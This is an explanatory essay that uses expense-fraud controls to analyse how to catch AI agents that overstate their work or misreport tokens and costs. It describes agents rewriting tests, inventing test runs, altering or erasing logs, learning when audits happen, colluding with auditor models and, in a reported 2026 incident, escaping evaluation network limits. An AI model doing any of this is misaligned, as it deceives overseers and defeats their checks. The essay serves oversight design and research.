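# Controls on expense-claim fraud, and whether they can detect AI systems that overstate their work or misreport resource use

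## Expense fraud, its controls, and the AI behaviour compared with it

Expense-reimbursement fraud is workplace fraud in which an employee claims repayment for fictitious or inflated business expenses. The employer relies on a form and receipts because its finance staff did not see the money being spent. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the largest association of anti-fraud professionals, classes it as asset misappropriation, which is the theft or misuse of an employer's resources. It featured in 13% of the 2,402 cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*. Employers try to control it with receipts, automated checks, the separation of approval from payment, audits of a sample of claims, and tip-off lines.

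Companies that use artificial intelligence receive similar claims. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. It usually ends with a report of what it did, and often nobody watched it work. The provider, the company that runs the model, bills for computation on machines the customer never sees. Employees, agents and providers are all claimants, because each reports work or costs to someone who did not witness them and gains if that person believes the report. An agent's gain is less tangible than money. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that a grader accepts, so a report that looks complete can earn reward even if the work is not.

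### One claim, from submission to audit

In the Journal of Accountancy's *How to stop expense reimbursement fraud* (2016), Cecilia Locati, a consultant on internal fraud, described a padded expense claim. A sales manager at a food company visited a client by train. Two months later he claimed mileage for the same trip, as if he had driven.

The form was on paper, and the company had no written travel policy, only an understanding that people would use common sense. The form went first to the sales director for a signature. He travelled constantly, trusted his manager and had time only to check that the total looked reasonable. It then went to the accountant, whose job was to confirm that the form was signed, the amounts were plausible and the receipts were attached. Nobody had asked her to read the dates on the receipts or compare the form with earlier ones, and she had been processing claims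 of this kind for three years.

This fraud was discovered by chance. The manager asked a new junior salesman to drop the form off on his way out. The junior had been on that trip, his first visit to a client, and remembered that they had gone by train. He mentioned it to the accountant, thinking somebody had mixed up the dates. She went back through six months of records and found that the manager regularly submitted train tickets and then, a month or two later, claimed mileage for the same journeys. He had also entered meals as weekday lunches with clients when the receipts were dated at weekends. The managing director ordered a longer search, which put the total at almost $16,000. The manager first said he must have confused a few dates, then admitted it, and the company dismissed him and asked for the money back.

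The company had the evidence all along, but its three-person process had no step in which anyone compared two documents. A written rule on which trips qualify for mileage might have stopped the claim at submission, and a director who read the dates could have refused it. A search for earlier claims on the same trip would have caught it before payment, and a periodic audit would have found it afterwards.

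### Four ways to falsify a claim

Joseph Wells, who founded ACFE, listed four methods in the Journal of Accountancy's *The Padding That Hurts* (2003), and ACFE still sorts expense schemes under the same four heads:

- Mischaracterised expenses: genuine paperwork for something that was not business, such as dinner with a friend entered as "business development".
- Overstated expenses: a real business cost at a higher figure, such as a taxi receipt altered from $10 to $40.
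- Fictitious expenses: a cost that never arose, with phony documents to support it, such as a hotel bill made on a home computer.
- Multiple reimbursements: one cost claimed more than once, such as a copied airline ticket that goes in again the following month.

The food company's manager used two of them. His mileage claims were multiple reimbursements in different paperwork, and his weekend meals were mischaracterised.

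Each method of expense fraud needs its own check because each leaves different evidence. An altered taxi receipt disagrees with the taxi firm's records, and an invented hotel stay does not appear in the hotel's records. The employer's own files contain both copies of a duplicate claim. A dinner claimed under a false purpose is harder to check because the receipt is authentic and the amount is correct, so somebody has to find out who attended.

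### How the controls work

A receipt supports an expense claim with the seller's word as well as the employee's, but it passes through the employee's hands. Wells described a senior vice-president, whom he called Murphy, who asked taxi drivers and restaurants for extra blank receipts and filled them in later. Employers therefore want independent evidence, meaning a record of the event that the claimant neither produced nor can alter. *The Challenges of Expense Account Fraud* (Sawayda, 2015), a teaching case from the University of New Mexico, gives several ways to get it: the airline can email its receipts to the employer, a taxi firm can bill the employer directly, and someone can make a courtesy call to the client to check whether the gift on the expense form arrived.

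Automated checks use software to compare every claim with the rules and with other claims. The software can look for the same date twice, a meal above the limit, or a trip that cost far more than a colleague's trip to the same city. It is cheap enough to use on every claim, whereas human review is not. However, it finds only contradictions within the data it has, so it would miss a dinner with a friend claimed as a business expense if the claim fits the rules and the other records.

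Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one person or system can request, approve, pay and record it. An employee who wants to cheat then needs either an accomplice or a colleague who does not check the claim. On paper, the food company had separated the claimant from the approver and the approver from the accountant, but this gave it very little protection because colleagues did not check the claims. Locati's remedy was to tell approvers which details to check and why. The control is even weaker against an accomplice, because the people who are supposed to check one another have agreed not to.

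In a sampling audit, the auditor checks a few claims thoroughly instead of checking all of them lightly. The auditor picks claims at random or by risk, then calls the hotel, reads the calendar and compares the claim with other records. Selection by risk focuses on claims that seem suspect, but an employee who works out the criteria can avoid being selected. Random selection gives employees no criteria to work out. Sawayda recommends it partly because of cost, since a large company can rarely audit every employee's account.

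A tip line lets people report a suspicion, usually in confidence. It reaches witnesses who don't appear in the paperwork. Murphy's case and the one at the food company each began with a colleague who had been on the trip, although neither colleague used a formal hotline.

These controls work in three ways. Prevention removes the opportunity for fraud. For example, employees cannot inflate a fare when the company books and pays for the flight itself. Detection finds false claims after they are made. Deterrence makes employees expect that a false claim will leave them worse off, so it depends on what they believe about the checks. This is why ACFE's checklist for employers includes whether they have told staff about their data analysis. A random audit that covers few claims can still deter many false ones if employees know that it happens and that false claims have consequences when found.

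The second condition failed in Murphy's case. The internal auditor documented at least $30,000 of phony charges over three years, and the matter went to the board, which decided to keep Murphy and not punish him. Detection had worked well, but anyone at the company who heard the outcome learned that padding expenses was fairly safe.

### The fraud triangle

Fraud examiners usually use the fraud triangle to explain why an employee cheats. The model goes back to Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers and names three conditions: pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Sawayda's example of pressure is a saleswoman whose company will not reimburse the tips she gives, so she recovers them by padding taxi and restaurant receipts. She has the opportunity because her supervisor barely reads the form. Her rationalisation is any reason she finds to think the padding is fair, for example that everybody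 does it. Murphy's rationalisation, which he gave to the audit committee, was that the false receipts only paid him back for cash he had spent and lost track of during hundreds of nights away from home for the company.

Most controls limit the opportunity for fraud, but employers can also reduce the pressure to commit it. Wells warned that a stingy reimbursement policy makes cheating more likely, because employees try to recover what they have spent out of pocket. He suggested a fairly generous daily allowance.

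### Agents, logs and tokens

A language model only produces text. When it works as an agent, it acts by writing requests in an agreed format, for example to run a test program. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out each request and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and this continues until it writes its final report. The runtime can record every request and result in an execution log. A reviewer can check the agent's report against this log, roughly as an auditor can check an expense form against the airline's booking record.

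The comparison holds only while the agent cannot write to the log. If the agent has free access to the file system where the log is stored, the log is little better evidence than a blank taxi receipt that the passenger filled in. Even a secure log can establish only that a test ran and what it returned, not whether the test was fair, just as a restaurant receipt establishes that a dinner took place but not who ate it.

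Providers charge for language models by the token. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, and is the unit in which the models read and write. The provider's accounting software counts the tokens, and the customer gets a total.

A customer who buys an agent's services receives two separate claims, the agent's report and the provider's bill. A model generates the report, and any figure in it for tokens or time may be a guess, since models often cannot see usage records. The bill comes from the provider's accounts, not from the model. A provider could bill correctly for an agent that invents its results, or overcharge for an agent that reports accurately, so a control on one claim does not check the other. An execution log that the customer keeps is good evidence of what the agent did. If the provider also operates the runtime, the log and the bill come from the same company, and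 the customer has no independent evidence of what the provider did.

The four expense schemes carry over to these two claimants unevenly. With invented examples, the pairs look like this:

| Expense scheme | Agent reporting its work | Provider billing for use |
|---|---|---|
| Mischaracterised | Rewrites a failing test so that it passes, and reports a repaired bug | Answers with a cheaper model at the dearer model's price |
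| Overstated | Converts six files and reports ten | Bills for more tokens than the model processed |
| Fictitious | Reports a test run that appears nowhere in the execution log | Bills for hidden reasoning that the model never produced |
| Multiple reimbursement | No close match, unless someone pays or scores the agent per item | Charges twice for one request, for instance after a retry |

The overstated and fictitious rows match closely. The agent's cases in both rows are overstated completion, a report that credits an agent with more finished work than its execution log or the result supports. The mischaracterised row matches only in part. An employee mislabels a dinner because he wanted the dinner, whereas the agent that rewrote the test consumed nothing for itself. Both cases involve a false description of something real, which a receipt cannot expose.

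Some of the AI behaviour has no counterpart among expense schemes. Employees who commit expense fraud inflate their claims, but an agent with a budget of time or tokens could report using less than it did. The term "resource misreporting", meaning false statements about tokens, time, money or computation, therefore has to cover both overstatement and understatement. The closest match in ACFE's classification is companies concealing costs to look more profitable, which falls under financial statement fraud, a separate branch from expense schemes.

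The agent's report of finished work also differs from an expense claim because it concerns work done, not money spent. An accountant might sooner compare it with a payroll scheme, in which an employee claims overtime for hours not worked. The provider is a supplier, so inflating its invoices would not count as occupational fraud, a term ACFE reserves for people who exploit their own job. The expense comparison is still useful for both the agent and the provider, because expense controls are meant for cases where the payer was not there to see what happened.

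### Does the fraud triangle need a human mind?

The fraud triangle applies to a provider without adjustment, because a provider is a company of people who need revenue, but it is harder to apply to the model. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems that keeps the three conditions and adds a fourth, technical opacity, meaning that even a diligent overseer may be unable to see how a system reached its output. The paper separates opacity from opportunity because opportunity is a gap in oversight that somebody could close, whereas an opaque system is hard to oversee by its nature. Its example is a hypothetical healthcare billing algorithm that learns that recording a more serious diagnosis brings faster approval and higher payment, and begins to favour such diagnoses although nobody told it to.

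Two of the four conditions, pressure and rationalisation, originally assumed a human mind. Pressure meant debt, addiction or stress, and rationalisation meant reconciling the act with one's self-image beforehand. Zweers and colleagues hold that AI systems have neither, and they apply both conditions to the organisation instead. Pressure becomes a company's need to hit its targets, and rationalisation becomes the story its staff tell about efficiency or innovation. Opportunity and technical opacity can exist even if the system has no mind. For example, a log that nobody reads is an opportunity for a person or an AI system.

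Other researchers apply the fraud triangle to the agent itself. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour in agents, relabels the corners as perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning, arguing that a system pursuing goals under constraints is similar enough to a person doing so. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) provides some experimental support. When put under pressure with cues such as urgent wording, agents produced justifications for breaking safety rules. Asking them to reflect on their conduct often made things worse, because they improved the justification without correcting the violation. However, the experiments applied pressure only through text, and another language model scored the rationalisations, with a small subset checked against human ratings.

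The result is evidence that agents write the same kind of excuses as people who are rationalising. It does not establish that the excuses make the act more bearable for the agent, as they do for people. This may not matter much to someone designing controls, because the researchers' practical advice, to keep pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions, holds either way.

The case for opacity as the fourth corner of the diamond is weaker. Zweers and colleagues interviewed four auditors from two of the Big Four firms. Two thought opacity was a modern form of opportunity, and two thought it was a different kind of risk. The diamond's inventors acknowledge that nobody has yet tried it in a real audit. Opacity also seems less of an obstacle when checking for overstated completion than when checking a loan decision or a diagnosis. An auditor can read the execution log to learn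 whether an agent ran the test it reported, without knowing how the model works internally. Opacity becomes an obstacle when the auditor needs to know why the agent misreported.

### False reports without intent

Whether conduct counts as fraud depends on intent. ACFE defines occupational fraud as the deliberate misuse of an employer's resources, so an honest mistake is an error, however large. Zweers and colleagues apply the term inconsistently. They define fraud in AI systems as intentional misuse, yet they call the billing algorithm's conduct fraud even though, by their own account, no person intended it. Under their definition, it would become fraud only once somebody noticed the overcharging and let it continue.

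A report is false if it doesn't match what happened, whatever the agent intended. An agent might report an unfinished task as finished because it misread a tool's output, because an early step had dropped out of the text it was working from, or because training had rewarded confident summaries. It might also have meant to mislead, in some sense that philosophers and engineers still dispute. The term "overstated completion" covers all these cases because the report differs from the execution log in the same way in each.

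Investigators can therefore detect misreporting before they know its cause, and in expense cases they generally do. The junior salesman thought he was reporting a muddle over dates. The accountant could search the files without first deciding whether he was right, because she was comparing documents with each other. Intent came up later, when the manager said he had been confused and the pattern of claims made that impossible to believe.

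Intent does matter later, when an employer has to decide whether to correct someone or dismiss them. It also affects how long a control keeps working. An employee who confuses dates will do so at about the same rate after the company starts checking for duplicates, but one who is stealing will look for claims that the check misses. If training rewards false reports that get past the checker, an AI system could also adapt to evade it, even without anything that deserves to be called intent.

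In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders, by establishing their identity, limiting their access and logging their actions. He considers these controls necessary whatever a model's motives, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker.

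Several of his recommendations resemble expense controls. He asks for independent evidence: every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record, so that a company can reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's account. He also recommends a form of segregation of duties, in which no model verifies its own work or controls both a system's behaviour and the evidence about that behaviour. He separates the model from the runtime, which he calls the harness, for the same reason. Companies can use models to check one another, but he warns that having one opaque model monitor another may leave them knowing no more than before, much as the second signature did at the food company.

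Nadella does not test his argument, and it covers only one of the two claimants, the model. He says that a provider's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility, but his seven principles concern what models do inside a company. A customer could follow all seven and still have only the provider's own count of the tokens on the bill.

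## What the theory of auditing predicts about false claims

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how often an auditor must check reports to deter false ones. Their models first dealt with crime and tax evasion, and in 2026 several papers applied them to AI agents. The main results are short calculations that each depend on assumptions about how the claimant behaves.

### When a false claim stops paying

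In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker modelled a person who commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to a taxpayer who decides how much income to declare without knowing whether the tax office will investigate. An employee filling in an expense form faces much the same decision.

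Suppose that an employee would gain an amount g from a false claim, and that the employer audits each claim with probability p. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the employee then has to return g and pay a fine F. The false claim brings in g with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p, so its average value is (1 − p)g − pF. An honest claim is worth zero, because it only returns money the employee has already spent. Honesty is at least as good a choice when the false claim is worth zero or less, and rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

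p ≥ g / (F + g)

If the gain is $50 and the fine is $950, the employer has to audit at least 50/1,000 of claims, or 5%. If audits detect a false claim only half the time, the required rate doubles to 10%.

Few employers can fine their staff, so F stands for everything the employee loses beyond the money itself, mostly the job and the reputation that goes with it. Becker similarly converted prison sentences into the sum of money that would hurt the offender as much.

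When F is zero, the condition becomes p ≥ 1. An employee who risks only repayment loses nothing by making a false claim, so the employer would have to audit every claim. Murphy's company was in roughly this position after the board kept him on without punishment.

Under this condition, an employer can also trade audits against penalties. For the same $50 gain, a fine of $4,950 allows an audit rate of 1%, while a fine of $50 requires a rate of 50%. Audits cost money and heavier fines cost very little, so in theory the cheapest policy is to audit almost nobody and fine heavily. Becker reached this conclusion for offenders who care only about the average outcome. He noted that English-speaking countries came close to this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture, but that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment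 seems too severe. A manager may be just as reluctant to end someone's career over a $50 taxi fare.

Deterrence also depends on the claimant's attitude to risk. Becker showed that people who enjoy risk are deterred more by a percentage increase in the probability of punishment than by an equal percentage increase in its severity, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. Judges had long believed that certainty deters better than severity, and the state data on seven felonies that Becker cited mostly supported them. He inferred that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. However, the data would look the same if offenders barely thought about the size of an unlikely penalty.

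Any two audit policies with the same expected fine (the audit probability p times the fine F) should deter a risk-neutral claimant about equally. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction by training language models under different audit rates, and found that frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones.

### Why audits have to be unpredictable

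The deterrence condition takes the audit rate as given, but the employer chooses it, and the best rate depends on how often employees file false claims. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose an audit costs the employer $20 and catching a false claim recovers the $50. The employee also loses a job worth $950 to them, but the employer gains nothing from that.

No fixed pair of choices can last. If the employer never audits, the employee cheats. If the employee always cheats, the employer audits, since spending $20 recovers $50. Constant auditing makes the employee honest, but then the audits recover nothing, so the employer stops and the cycle starts again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both sides choose at random. The employer audits 5% of claims, which makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for the employee. The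 employee cheats 40% of the time, so an audit recovers an average of $20 (40% of $50), the same as it costs.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar game between two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. In equilibrium, the solver's rate of misconduct depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, and the audit rate depends on the solver's. A heavier penalty for the solver therefore lowers the audit rate and leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged. In the expense example, suppose the employee's loss on being caught, including the $50, rises from $1,000 to $10,000. The equilibrium audit rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the employee still cheats 40% of the time. The heavier penalty deters cheating at first, but rarer cheating gives the employer less reason to audit. Agarwal and colleagues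 also found that players who adjust gradually, as models do in training, do not generally settle at this equilibrium. They propose a controller that keeps changing the rewards as the two models adapt.

An employer can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it audits slightly more than 5% of claims, cheating no longer pays, and the audits cost just over $1 per claim on average. In the equilibrium without commitment, the employer loses an average of $20 per claim, whether to fraud or to audits. The commitment is hard to keep because, when it works, the auditors find almost nothing, and a manager looking for savings may conclude that the company no longer needs them. One way to keep the commitment is to set a fixed audit quota that managers cannot cut during the year.

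The employee must also be unable to predict which claims the employer will audit. An employer that checks every twentieth claim has an audit rate of 5%, but an employee who knows the pattern can cheat on the other nineteen. Similarly, if the employer checks every claim above $75, employees can claim $74. Economists call a cluster of claims just below a threshold "bunching" and treat it as a sign that people are avoiding a rule. Wang and colleagues borrowed this test from research on taxpayers to look for the same behaviour in language models.

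*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* applies unpredictability to testing AI systems. An agent that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test cannot limit its misconduct to real tasks. This uncertainty could lead a badly behaved agent to reveal itself during a test, or to behave well throughout. An audited task should therefore look like any other until the agent has submitted its report on the finished work.

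### Why checking every claim can be wasteful

Checking every claim would make prediction pointless, but in the example above it costs $20 per claim and prevents no more fraud than a reliable 5% audit. Robert Townsend's 1979 theory of costly verification explains which reports are worth checking. He studied a lender who can learn a borrower's true profit only by paying for an inspection. If inspections cannot be random, the best arrangement is a fixed repayment. The lender inspects only when the borrower reports being unable to pay, because a borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying about profits above that amount.

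A daily travel allowance works in a similar way. If the company pays every traveller $60 a day for meals, whatever they spend, nobody can gain by lying about what they spent, so the company has no reason to collect receipts. It needs to check only requests for more than $60. By contrast, a rule that employees may claim their actual costs up to $60 without a receipt gives anyone who spent $20 a reason to claim $59.

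Checking an AI agent's work can take nearly as much effort as doing it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that when one agent delegates to others, the supervisor often cannot easily verify the intermediate steps, and the subordinate agents may have reasons to distort what they reveal. Townsend's result suggests concentrating checks on the reports that bring the agent a reward. A report that a task is finished deserves more checking than a report of failure, provided that failure is rewarded less.

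### How many audits it takes to find a false claim

An employer may also want to know whether it has a problem at all. Suppose that a fraction r of all claims is false and that an audit recognises a false claim with probability s. One randomly chosen audit then finds a false claim with probability rs and finds nothing with probability 1 − rs. The chance that n such audits all find nothing is (1 − rs) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, that product must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

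n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rs)

If 2% of claims are false and audits never miss a false claim, an organisation must audit 149 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim. If audits recognise only half of the false claims they examine, it must audit 299. The number required is about 3/(rs), where r is the share of claims that are false and s is the probability that an audit recognises a false claim.

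The sample size needed to detect fraud depends heavily on how rare fraud is, but hardly at all on the size of the company, as long as the sample is a small part of all claims. If one claim in a thousand is false, even an auditor who never misses a false claim must check 2,995 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A sample large enough to find one false claim may miss most of the others. If 200 of 10,000 claims are false, 149 perfect audits find about three on average. An auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of claims are false, but only if auditors recognise every false claim they examine. If s, the probability that an auditor recognises a false claim, is 0.5, auditors might have an even chance of recognising each one, or they might always recognise altered receipts and never recognise a dinner with a friend claimed as a business expense. In the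 second case, no sample will uncover the dinners. For a customer with no independent evidence of a provider's token counts, s is close to zero, and the sample needed to find a false bill grows without limit as s approaches zero.

Repeated fraud is easier to find. If someone files one false claim a month for three years and the employer audits a random 5% of all claims, there is an 84% chance that it will audit at least one of the false ones. Even a small random sample might well have included one of the food company manager's mileage claims, but the auditor would still have had to compare it with his earlier ones.

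### Why most automated flags can be wrong

Automated checks avoid the sampling problem because software can examine every claim, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims are false, and that the software flags 90% of false claims and 2% of honest ones. It would catch 90 of the 100 false claims but also flag 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, would be correct.

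Better detection hardly changes this. If the software caught all 100 false claims, 34% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%. The share also depends on how common false claims are. If 20% of claims were false, about 92% of the original software's flags would be correct. The same checker could therefore be nearly useless on one company's expense forms and very useful on the reports of an agent that often overstates its work.

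False alarms weaken deterrence when people have to review the flags. If the reviewers have time for only 100 of the 288 flags and choose them at random, they will find about 31 false claims, and the chance of catching any given false claim falls from 90% to 31%. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators that use AI to find violations. It finds that when human review is scarce, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection, and a partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence.

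### Why two checkers need to make different mistakes

Segregation of duties adds people to the process, and the benefit depends on whether they miss the same false claims. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of those the first let through, so together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

If their errors are correlated, the calculation needs another term. Write m for the share each checker misses and c for the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that one checker's miss is no guide to the other's and 1 means that they always miss the same claims. The share that both miss is then:

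m² + c × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and c = 0.6, both checkers miss 13.6% of false claims (0.04 + 0.096), more than three times the 4% that two independent checkers would miss. The second checker catches only 32% of the false claims that got past the first, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

At the food company, the sales director and the accountant made almost perfectly correlated errors on the repeated train journeys, because neither compared dates. A second checker who telephones the client is more useful than one who rereads the form, even if the caller is less careful, because the caller can learn something that isn't on the form.

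The same reasoning casts doubt on using one AI model to check another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an agent and an AI auditor with the same underlying assumptions will have the same blind spots, so a successful check gives false confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) says that shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes may make AI systems' work more correlated than people's work. The benefit of a second model depends on how strong the correlation is, and neither argument gives a figure for it. With a correlation of 0.1, the two checkers in the example would miss 5.6% of false claims, and with a correlation of 0.9 they would miss 18.4%.

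### When the checker takes the claimant's side

Checkers can make correlated errors without any agreement between them, but collusion requires one. Jean Tirole's 1986 theory of collusion involves an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker, and can hide it but not invent it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it.

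In the earlier example, an employee whose false claim is exposed loses the $50 and the $950, or $1,000 in total. He would therefore pay the checker up to $1,000 to stay silent. To prevent this, the employer has to make an honest report worth at least that much to the checker, or somewhat less if a secret payment is risky or hard to arrange. The bribe can also be a favor. For example, a manager might approve an employee's doubtful claim because the employee will overlook one of the manager's own.

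Collusion makes severe penalties less attractive than they appear in the deterrence condition. A fine of $4,950 lets the employer cut audits to 1%, but it also raises the bribe an employee would pay to $5,000. If the employer rewards checkers for each false claim they report, checkers who can fabricate evidence could earn the reward by accusing honest colleagues. Records that go directly from the airline to two separate departments avoid both problems, because no single checker can suppress them.

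Agarwal and colleagues treat collusion as a risk for AI systems too, so they set the rewards of the solver and the auditor together. Two models can collude without exchanging anything. If training rewarded one for getting its reports approved and the other for approving them, both would gain from an approved false report.

### Claimants who can hide the evidence

Most of these calculations assume that a false claim leaves evidence an audit can find. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) dropped that assumption. In their model, a provider sets an agent's training objective and decides how often to audit it at random. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it. It might rewrite its command history or work through a part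 of the system that keeps fewer logs.

The provider in this model has an advantage over an employer. An employee cannot lose more than he owns, and he can resign if the risks seem unfair. An agent's provider writes the objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. Gans and Holden found that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
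- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

The condition on evidence extends the original deterrence condition. For each way of hiding a violation, take the gain that remains after the cost of concealment. Divide it by the chance that an audit still finds the violation, and then by the penalty. The provider needs an audit rate at least as high as the largest of the results. With a gain of $50, a total penalty of $1,000 and invented costs of concealment, the figures are:

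| What the claimant does with the evidence | Cost to the claimant | Chance that an audit still finds the violation | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | $0 | 100% | 5% |
| Alters it | $10 | 20% | 20% |
| Erases it | $30 | 0% | No rate is enough |

A tenfold penalty would cut the audit rate needed to deter alteration from 20% to 2%, but it would not deter erasure, because a claimant who leaves no evidence never pays the penalty. The provider would have to deter erasure another way, such as by storing the log where the agent cannot reach it, making erasure cost more than $50, or giving the agent credit for admitting that it did not finish. Credit worth $25 would halve the gain from a false report, so erasing the evidence for $30 would no longer be profitable.

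Concealment also makes audit results harder to interpret. Gans and Holden showed that more frequent audits deter some agents but lead those that still break the rules to hide their violations better, so auditors may catch a smaller share of the remaining violators. Suppose that the penalty is $1,000 and that spending $100 on concealment reduces the chance that an audit discovers the fraud from 100% to 20%. At an audit rate of 10%, claimants with gains of $120 and $200 both cheat openly, and the employer catches each of them 10% of the time. At an audit rate of 20%, cheating no longer pays for the claimant with the $120 gain. The other claimant still cheats but now conceals it, and the employer's chance of catching him falls from 10% to 4%.

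Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, found a related effect in a model of tax evasion. Larger fines and more effective audits encouraged taxpayers to try harder to conceal their evasion, and once the government adjusted the tax rate in response, its expected revenue was no higher than before.

Suppose a claimant can pay $10 to find out whether an audit is coming. He then cheats only when no audit is due, and earns $50 × (1 − p) − $10 on average, where p is the audit rate. Cheating stays profitable until the audit rate reaches 80%, whatever the fine, because he never pays it. Gans and Holden proved more generally that if an agent can buy this information, the audit rate has a minimum that larger penalties do not reduce. Rare audits with large fines, which look cheapest in Becker's model, are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out when it will be audited.

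The model has been applied to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the strings of text, called flags, that they found there. Many already had the flags by unauthorised means, but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check on how they had obtained them. A published description of the test had led them to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader did not make it.

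Gans and Holden concluded that the evidence of the main violation had survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The failures were in the penalty and in the timing of the audit decision. The agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, which would lose them only the credit for the task. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, and the grader gave no credit for stopping, so an unauthorised attempt could not leave the agents worse off. The provider had also decided in advance how its grader would work, so the agents could benefit from learning how it worked.

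The incident illustrates the model well but does not test it, because Gans and Holden fitted the explanation to it afterwards. The provider in their model also has powers that a real one may lack. They acknowledge that a stated penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options, and that concealment may require no sacrifice from an agent that uses the provider's own computers. A customer that buys an agent's services is in an even weaker position, because it usually does not control the training objective.

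### What the results assume about the claimant

Each result depends on assumptions that observation or experiment could contradict:

- Deterrence condition: the claimant has a rough idea of the audit rate and cares about the penalty. If false claims do not fall when the employer announces more audits, the assumption is wrong. For an AI model, the penalty has to affect training or some other process that changes its behaviour.
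- Inspection game: the claimant learns the pattern of audits and responds to it. Claims should then cluster just below known thresholds, and false claims should increase where audits are known to be absent.
- Costly verification: the claimant lies only in the direction that pays. Agents that often report finished work as unfinished, or overstate their costs without gaining by it, would need checks in both directions.
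- Sample size: the claimant cannot steer the selection of claims or repair a false one after selection, and auditors know how often they miss false claims. Planting known false claims among real ones would measure the misses.
- Automated flags: the claimant does not adapt to the software. If the share of false claims it catches declines after claimants have had time to learn its rules, the original accuracy figures no longer apply.
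- Independent checkers: the claimant cannot choose the kind of falsehood that both checkers miss. Giving both the same false claims would reveal how much their errors overlap.
- Collusion: the claimant has something to offer the checker and can rely on the checker to keep quiet. Collusion should become rarer when the employer rotates checkers or assigns them at random.
- Concealment: the claimant understands how the audit works, and hiding evidence costs something. If an agent can erase its log for free, larger penalties should make no difference to its behaviour.

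## What fraud case files and surveys show about expense controls

Much of what organisations know about expense fraud comes from investigators' case files, with further evidence from public auditors and survey companies. None of this evidence comes from experiments, so it describes detected frauds better than it shows whether a particular control prevented any.

### Where the case files come from

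For its 2026 study, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

This collection excludes frauds that nobody noticed and suspicions that nobody resolved. It also under-represents small frauds, because an examiner who handled a $5,000 expense fraud and a $200,000 billing fraud would have described only the billing fraud. Most of the examiners (59%) had investigated more than five cases in the previous two years, so they left out most of their cases. The share of cases that involved expense schemes (13%) therefore does not measure how common expense fraud is, and the losses in those cases are probably larger than in a typical expense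 fraud.

### Why small expense frauds last

Expense schemes featured in 306 of the cases, with a median loss of $36,000. They ran for a median of 18 months before anyone detected them, compared with 12 months for all frauds. Only financial statement fraud lasted longer, at 24 months. Expense schemes cost employers $1,900 per month, compared with $9,400 across all frauds. In the 169 expense cases for which ACFE gives a fuller breakdown, a quarter of the employers lost $10,000 or less and a quarter lost $100,000 or more.

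A loss of $1,900 a month is about $90 per working day, roughly the price of a client dinner or a couple of taxi rides. An approver who checks only whether the total is reasonable, as the food company's sales director did, has no reason to stop a claim of that size. The monthly total is also too small to stand out in most travel budgets. Somebody has to compare many claims to see the fraud.

Some expense frauds may also last because the person filing the claims outranks the person checking them. Expense schemes featured in 29% of the frauds by executives and upper managers, but in only 5% of those by customer service staff. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

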